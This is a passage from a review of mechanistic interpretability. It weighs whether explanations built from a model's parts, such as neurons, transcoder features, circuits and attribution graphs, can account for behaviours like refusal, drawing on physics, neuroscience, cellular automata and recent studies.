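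Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, explain what safety researchers could gain from this. They want to be able to show that, given a coarse description of a model, changes confined to the discarded details cannot alter some chosen behaviour by more than a small amount ε. Circuit researchers need a guarantee of this kind. In the earlier equation f(x) = c(x) + r(x), where r(x) is what a circuit leaves out, it would mean

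|r(x)| ≤ ε

for every input x of interest, including inputs that nobody has tested. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic version is more achievable. That would be less use against an attacker, who deliberately searches for the rare exceptions.

This is still a research programme, and its proponents acknowledge the obstacles. Physicists can usually order the parts of a system by distance or energy. In a language model, the candidates for this ordering include the length of a stretch of text and the main patterns of variation in the activations, but nobody knows which is right or how to combine them. Researchers have also yet to find the principles needed for the rescaling step. *Renormalization Roadmap* adds that neural networks lack levels separated by many orders of magnitude, and that a concept like deception may not emerge from coarse-graining. An earlier post, *Renormalization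 Redux*, cites promising experiments on recognising handwritten digits but describes the results as unlikely to extend much beyond such simple tasks.

A commenter on that post imagined giving physicists chemical measurements from every point in a tiger's body, in scrambled order. The physicists might work out the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but could they discover that it has cells and tissues? The authors replied that physicists already deal with mixed cases, such as metals with impurities, where they can model the nearest impurities one by one and treat distant ones as statistical noise. Likewise, researchers might describe the few circuits that matter most to a behaviour and average over the rest. They would first have to identify those circuits, which would still require the methods that circuit researchers use now.

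### Computational irreducibility

Some scientists doubt that a simpler description of a neural network exists. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out every step. Wolfram (2024), in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues that machine learning gets its power from such processes. Training keeps whatever works, whether or not a person could understand it, and even the very simple learning systems Wolfram built look complicated inside. Wolfram concludes that researchers can trace a network's steps but should not expect a general explanation of why they work.

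*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 post, applies this argument to circuits. If advanced AI systems are irreducible, the fastest way to predict what one will do in a given environment is to run it there, even for someone who knows its circuits. The post compares circuit research to the Human Brain Project, which tried for years to simulate the brain from its neurons up and, according to the post, failed.

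However, a process can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed this with cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible rules, they looked for a way to group cells into blocks so that another rule would predict what happened to the blocks. Running the original rule and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping first and then running the new rule. Causal abstraction imposes the same kind of condition on a high-level model of a network.

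Researchers found coarser descriptions for 240 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Someone who only wants to know how long the solid blocks of 1s will last can therefore skip most of the computation.

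Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but the simple prediction that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is trivial. The rule never produces the sequence 01010, so they can predict that no block will contain it at any step after the first. This prediction is always right but gives the observer almost no information. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no simplification for the remaining 16 rules, perhaps because they lacked computing power.

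An irreducible system may therefore still have a useful simplification. Wolfram accepts that such systems always have some predictable features, but wonders whether these will be the ones people care about. In a language model, refusal might be one such feature, because developers usually want to know whether the model will refuse, not the exact words it will use. A commenter on "The limited upside of interpretability" similarly argues that someone who roughly knows how the chess-playing program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

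A theorem supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry about edge cases. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), it shows that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. This rules out a short explanation of everything the model does, but still allows a short explanation of refusal that fails only on inputs unrelated to refusal. Irreducibility is also less of a problem for explaining something that has already happened. Ecologists quoted in *The limited upside of interpretability* say that they can often explain a change in an ecosystem afterwards even if they could not have predicted it. The same may be true of someone investigating why a model misbehaved.

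### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists have worried for decades about whether studying a system's parts can explain what it does. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy many working radios and remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds that the music stops without the aerial, but another finds that a different part is essential and the aerial isn't. Eventually someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs.

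A complete catalogue of such results would help if one part had visibly burnt out, but not if several parts were out of tune, because their appearance and connections would be normal. An engineer could fix the radio because engineers share a precise language for describing circuits, which Lazebnik argues biology lacks. Engineers' diagrams give quantities, such as the capacitance of each capacitor, and use standard symbols that let them recognise familiar modules, such as amplifiers, in a device they have never seen.

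Interpretability researchers can look up the value of every weight, but they have very few familiar modules. Induction heads are one of the best candidates, because researchers can define them precisely and find them in many models. Even so, researchers misjudged what these heads contribute to few-shot learning.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's thought experiment into a real one. They used a simulation of all 3,510 switching transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from transistors through logic gates and adders to the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. The researchers could therefore check whether standard methods from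 neuroscience would lead to the right explanation.

In the main causal experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still start each game and draw its first frame. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of another 1,565 stopped none. Disabling any of 200 others stopped two games, and 186 more stopped only one when disabled.

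Those 186 transistors perform simple functions, such as parts of addition, that are not specific to any game, so a neuroscientist who concluded that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. One game happened to need a particular transistor while it was starting, and the other two did not. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but it was misleading about what they do. An ablation study of refusal could mislead in the same way. If a model stops refusing when researchers remove an attention head, the head may do something general that refusal requires.

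The other methods found real patterns but explained little. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five the researchers showed directly helped set it. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are important to the chip, but finding them did not reveal how it processes information, and accurate probes have the same limitation in language models.

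Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and as much data as they wanted, so a lack of either cannot explain the result. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instructions the chip ran. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by patching activations between prompts that differ in a single word. Jonas and Kording also say that better theories would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Causal abstraction likewise starts with a hypothesis about the computation.

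The comparison with a processor may be too pessimistic in one respect. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ because their cartridges hold different programs, so the difference shouldn't be expected to show up in the processor. A language model's prompt is somewhat like a program, but training also stores a great deal in the weights, so a model is more likely to have parts that specialise in refusal than a processor is to have transistors that specialise in Donkey Kong.

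### The worm with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. *Emergent dynamics in a robotic model based on the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* recounts that the worm was the first animal with a complete connectome, or map of the connections between its neurons. Researchers published that map in 1986. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) still describes the circuits behind the worm's behaviour as incompletely understood and the functions of many neurons as unknown.

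The worm's wiring map leaves out much of what its neurons do. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head, and found reliable signals in 1,310. Their simulation of the worm's responses, based on its wiring, correctly predicted that some pairs would tend to respond more strongly than others, but overall it agreed poorly with the measurements. Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the data improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

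Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a direct connection. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this "wireless" signalling. Randi and colleagues found that the wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that lack much of this signalling. Their direct measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring did. Others have made progress on parts of the problem. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models the neurons that control the worm's common movements.

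A transformer's weights specify the strength and sign of every connection, and information moves only through known operations, with no equivalent of the worm's wireless signalling. The difficulty of explaining the worm's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that circuit research will fail, because much of that difficulty came from missing information. The microprocessor is a more worrying comparison because researchers had complete information about it.

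### How language models differ

Researchers can read every activation in a language model, change it and run the model again under identical conditions. Worm researchers cannot do this. When Randi and colleagues repeated a stimulation, the response often varied in size and sometimes changed sign. "The limited upside of interpretability" accepts that better access will speed up research, but only moderately. Better access should at least help researchers discard wrong explanations faster, but researchers could not tell from similar access to a microprocessor which explanations to try.

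Training makes the comparison with gases especially doubtful. Molecules don't adapt to each other, but training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so one part may come to depend on fine details of another. Training also need not produce the tidy modules that engineers built into the 6502. It does give researchers another source of evidence, since they can save copies of a model as it learns or train it again under different conditions. Olsson and colleagues did both in their work on induction heads.

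A model may still work when researchers remove one part at a time, but this doesn't show that they can ignore all the parts they removed, in the way they can ignore small details that average out in a gas. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small could do without its later MLPs when researchers removed them one at a time, but not when they removed them all at once.

The examples from physics, biology and engineering show that parts and wholes can be related in all these ways, but not which relation holds in language models. The answer may differ from one behaviour to another. Researchers could test a proposed explanation of refusal by simultaneously disturbing many of the details it leaves out, on prompts they had not used to find it. If refusals stayed the same, that would be evidence that those details can be ignored, at least for prompts of that kind.

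## Whether a model has one correct set of parts

Researchers have no agreed list of parts for a language model, whereas biologists agree on which of the roundworm's cells are neurons and engineers on which components of the 6502 are transistors. Researchers have explained models' behaviour with attention heads, neurons, single channels and the features of sparse autoencoders, and each choice gives a different diagram. If an explanation of refusal appears in only one of these diagrams, it may be due more to the method used to divide the model into parts than to the model itself.

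Debates about a model's parts often mix up three claims: that people can name the parts, that no other set of parts fits the evidence equally well, and that the named parts explain what the model does. Even if people could name every part, a different set might fit the evidence equally well, and the names might not show how the model comes to refuse a request.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features

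Neurons are the obvious candidates, because every MLP contains them and nobody has to train a second network to find them. The output of an MLP is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activation of the first neuron, and w₁ is the vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. In many recent models an activation can be negative, and the neuron then adds the opposite vector.

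*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. A single neuron often responded to unrelated inputs, models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. Early attempts to name neurons also went badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field began to study learned features instead.

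Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation became superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that this is only one of several explanations. Suppose one feature gives a pair of neurons the activations (1, 1) and another gives them (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two neurons represent only two features, whose directions are at right angles. Evidence against superposition therefore doesn't by itself show that each neuron has one meaning.

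### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. In that version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car. If the network had been using superposition to save space, neurons in the smaller versions should have combined unrelated things.

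Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a signal for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and the original explanation was that the network stored the signal there for later neurons to recover. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

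Many of the odd mixtures that remain may come from how neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns against treating these percentages as precise, because they depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The improvement since 2023 is much larger than this uncertainty,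 but both the models and the tools have changed, so the audit does not show that neurons in the earlier models had one main job as often.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests more specific predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations.

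Tigges and colleagues also traced what activated each neuron and what later parts did with its output, then grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions included a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "Tornado", and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, they used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and checked what another model could predict from it. The model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, but the comparison passages were random text, which is probably easier to tell apart than text on a related subject. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron with the simulated activity repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text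 that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it did not mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still do different things on different texts, and knowing that it adds "John" does not reveal which John the model is representing.

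These findings counter the claim that neurons are generally unreadable, but *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others. It also finds that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap between their ranges. A neuron might therefore be easy to interpret if researchers consider how active it is, even if no single label covers everything it does.

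### How many neurons a prediction needs

The figure of 320 neurons per layer comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%.

Within every family of ordinary, dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still grew by a factor of

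36 × (21.5 / 37.9) ≈ 20

from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, though less steeply, partly because their models cover a narrower range of sizes.

A person can't read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each has a clear name. That many parts are needed to preserve nearly everything the model predicts about ordinary text, but a single task may need far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made from neurons are as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. The large count therefore gives more reason to doubt that anyone can write down a complete explanation of a model than to prefer learned features for explaining one task.

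inneratom-ai also questions how much of the sparsity in the Goodfire model comes from the neurons. The model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If researchers rank all the neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

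In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead. The researchers have not yet tried this on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. They are also preparing a study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

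The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that people wanted to understand models largely because models behave unexpectedly in new situations. It therefore calls for tests on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, the strange tokens that cause models to malfunction, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could hide a much larger rise on rare text such as harmful requests. An average over descriptions that mostly concern familiar topics could also hide poor results on such text.

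testingthewaters also proposes a simple test of whether named parts explain anything, which is whether an explanation tells someone more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. Suppose a neuron for dangerous chemicals is active on a question about bleach. A reader could have guessed that from the question. The neuron would be more informative if it helped to predict that the model would refuse one harmless question about bleach and answer another.

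### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even if everyone agreed to use neurons as the parts, there could be more than one good way to connect them into an explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and their assumptions together allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

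Their first network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One method works out "A or B" and "A and B", and answers 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another works out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answers 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
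|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods always give the right answer, so only the intermediate steps can show which one a network uses. To find these steps, Méloux and colleagues first tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched their activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average.

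They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to look for each one in the network. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and they found 159 different ways to map the algorithms onto groups of neurons. These maps were much simpler than the unrestricted ones that can make any algorithm fit, so allowing only simple maps did not solve the problem.

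The network has only six hidden neurons, so the 85 circuits overlap, and a circuit with one redundant connection counts as a separate explanation. The total therefore overstates the number of distinct explanations. The success of both algorithms is more troubling, because they involve different intermediate computations.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to tell from these results which effect would be stronger.

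A somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, gave a similar result. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. Choosing the smallest circuit may not leave just one, since several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

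Someone who only wants to control a model may not mind having several explanations of it. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Rival circuits are similarly harmless if they give the same predictions about everything a developer needs to know. But the developer has to know which is right if, for example, two accounts of refusal give the same predictions for every prompt in a test and different ones for an unfamiliar jailbreak or for the model's behaviour after further training.

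Sometimes a model has more than one circuit for a task, as with the name movers and their backups in the Mary and John task. Two studies could reasonably find different heads, depending on what each removed, and the correct account would include both groups. In other cases, it is unclear where a circuit begins and ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first treated how to mark out a circuit as a detail to fill in later, but came to see it as the central problem.

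### Explanations of untrained networks

A method can also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the ones that would succeed by chance. For example, about 10 of 200 unrelated measurements will pass the usual 5% significance test.

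*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats this with a version of the language model BERT with random weights. It has learned nothing, so it cannot contain a mechanism for judging whether a film review is positive. Even so, some patterns in its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 review sentences, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper also cites studies that used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in random transformers, and circuit searches to find explanations of random networks.

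A standard correction would remove the chance correlations but not the probe's success, which isn't due to chance. A random network scrambles the words in a sentence but does not erase them, so a probe can still learn which scrambled patterns go with positive reviews. The information is there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

The obvious control is to run the same analysis on a trained network and on several random copies of it. If B copies have random weights, and k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

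p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Other controls replace the weights of only one block, rotate the activations at random, shuffle the labels or use a copy from early in training. These test different things. Randomising one block, for example, tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Several need little enough compute to be used on large models.

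A comparison with random networks can show that a finding depends on training, but it can't show that the explanation is the right one. For that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would first say which questions it should answer, such as what happens to the output when they remove a given head. They would then measure its average error:

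L(e) = average over the questions of the gap between what the model does and what explanation e predicts

The evidence favours the explanation with the lowest error, but if several tie, researchers should report all of them and look for an experiment that separates them. The paper gives two reasons for ties. Probes and sparse autoencoders often have too much freedom to fit the data, which researchers can reduce by allowing only simpler explanations. Ablations often produce ties because a model has backup pathways, in which case researchers need more varied interventions, such as swapping activations between inputs or removing several parts at once.

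Some researchers would reply that these are faults of particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper answers that many of the fixes so far have been statistical controls, added one method at a time. Others hold that a network runs one true algorithm whether or not anyone can find it. That may be so, but researchers would still need evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. Pragmatists need controls too, because a method can do well on a practical benchmark for reasons unrelated to what its users think it detects.

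The same controls apply to the new work on neurons, because an AI agent that writes a plausible description for almost every neuron might also write one for almost any random direction. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their work on modes. Their simulations are also stronger evidence than a list of labels, since a description that only sounded plausible would not restore what the model loses when a neuron is removed.

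### Named parts with misleading connections

Even if researchers found parts that were all easy to name, they would still have to interpret the connections between them, which can mislead. The parts of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons, because the residual stream has much more need to save space.

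The direct influence of part A on part B depends on how closely the vector that A writes lines up with the vector that B reads:

virtual weight from A to B = (vector A writes) · (vector B reads)

If three features share a two-dimensional stream, the best way to keep them apart is to point them 120 degrees from each other. Each feature is meant to affect only its own reader, with a strength of 1, but it also affects the other two with a strength of cos 120° = −0.5. These six unintended connections exist because two dimensions are too few to avoid them. They do no harm if the features are never active together, but a researcher who reads the weights may think they have a purpose.

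Researchers at Anthropic call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant to the model's predictions or makes them worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found examples in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They described the model in terms of tokens, positions, output logits and features from a transcoder, which they trained as a more readable approximation of the MLP. This gave them about 331 million virtual weights.

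One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Both ends of this connection are tokens, so their meaning is clear. Someone who read only the weights would still wrongly conclude that the model had learned to put "utions" after "IN".

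Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, they estimated

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

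where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. If other parts of the model already make a token very unlikely, p is close to 0 and even a large weight has almost no effect. This is what happens to "utions". When the researchers sorted the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, after "T".

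Sorting this way does not always separate useful connections from interference. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. Large weights are also not always misleading. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest connections to pieces of Chinese characters, and these connections were among its most helpful.

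Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Yet tens of percent of all the weights still appeared to help at least slightly, which leaves tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. The researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights might be enough to keep 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and the estimate doesn't account for what happens when many weights are removed together.

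Turner and colleagues think the main problem is the set of parts they chose. The same model can have many connections between one set of parts and few between another. For instance, a set that grouped tokens by language or part of speech might need one connection where theirs needs thousands. This gives researchers a reason to prefer one set over another, even if they can name the parts in both. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), an earlier note, suggests that researchers' ability to give a general account of a model's mechanisms may depend on whether they can ignore interference weights.

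Neurons have the same problem because they also communicate through the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, but researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got the fact wrong. Naming the neurons may therefore show which concepts are involved without showing how the neurons combine to produce an answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in practical tests, neurons helped auditors examine finetuned models but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

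Anthropic's researchers originally turned to attribution graphs to avoid interference weights. A graph covers a single prompt, so it can leave out connections between features that are not active on that prompt. A connection missing from one graph may still matter on another prompt, which makes it harder to build a general account of the model from a collection of graphs.

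## Whether explanations of single prompts add up to a general account

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. It shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced others. A claim about a behaviour such as refusal covers countless prompts, so anyone who wants to support it with graphs has to show that what they found on a few prompts holds on the rest.

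Anthropic introduced the current method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works, mostly using a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

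The first step is to train a transcoder, a second network that predicts an MLP's output from its input using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, so researchers can follow how features in one layer affect features in a later one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already traced circuits this way in small models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024).

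Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer n is

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ

where aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₙ turns them into what they write at layer n. Training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

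The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

Next, the researchers replace every MLP with the transcoder's predictions. This replacement model is easier to interpret than the original but often behaves differently, because errors in one layer affect all the later ones. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between each real MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention patterns, so that every head attends to the same tokens as in the original model. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the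 transcoder is good, because the error nodes supply whatever it misses.

With these quantities fixed, the influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) measures how well what s writes lines up with what t reads, added up over every route between them. A route can stay in the residual stream at one token or pass through attention heads to a later token. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges, and t is active if that total exceeds its threshold. With invented numbers, the inputs to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might be:

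| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.2 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the threshold is 1.5, the "Austin" feature is active. The graph also predicts that without the "Texas" feature, the total would be 1.0 and the "Austin" feature would turn off.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the table of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

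B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt that a smaller model related to Haiku completed with the acronym "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered here. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the manual work, while *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies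 on human experts to derive the final circuit.

The last step is to change the activity of a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The two steps from Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin".

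They tested the two-step path by inhibiting one group of features at a time. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The same kind of swap worked with places that are not US states, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

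The swap resembles an interchange intervention on a high-level model that first finds the state and then its capital. It is a looser test because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features instead of copying their values from another run. The method also guarantees some agreement with the graph, since it holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee.

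The finding also holds in another model. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes replications by several organisations, including one on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given a similar sentence about Dallas, Gemma-2-2B also activated "Texas" features before "Austin" ones and had shortcuts alongside them. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Haiku case studies using ordinary neurons and got similar results, which suggests that at least some findings do not depend on transcoders.

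### How much of the output the features explain

Running the replacement model without error nodes is the hardest test of whether the parts combine into the whole. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence, which are usually easy to predict.

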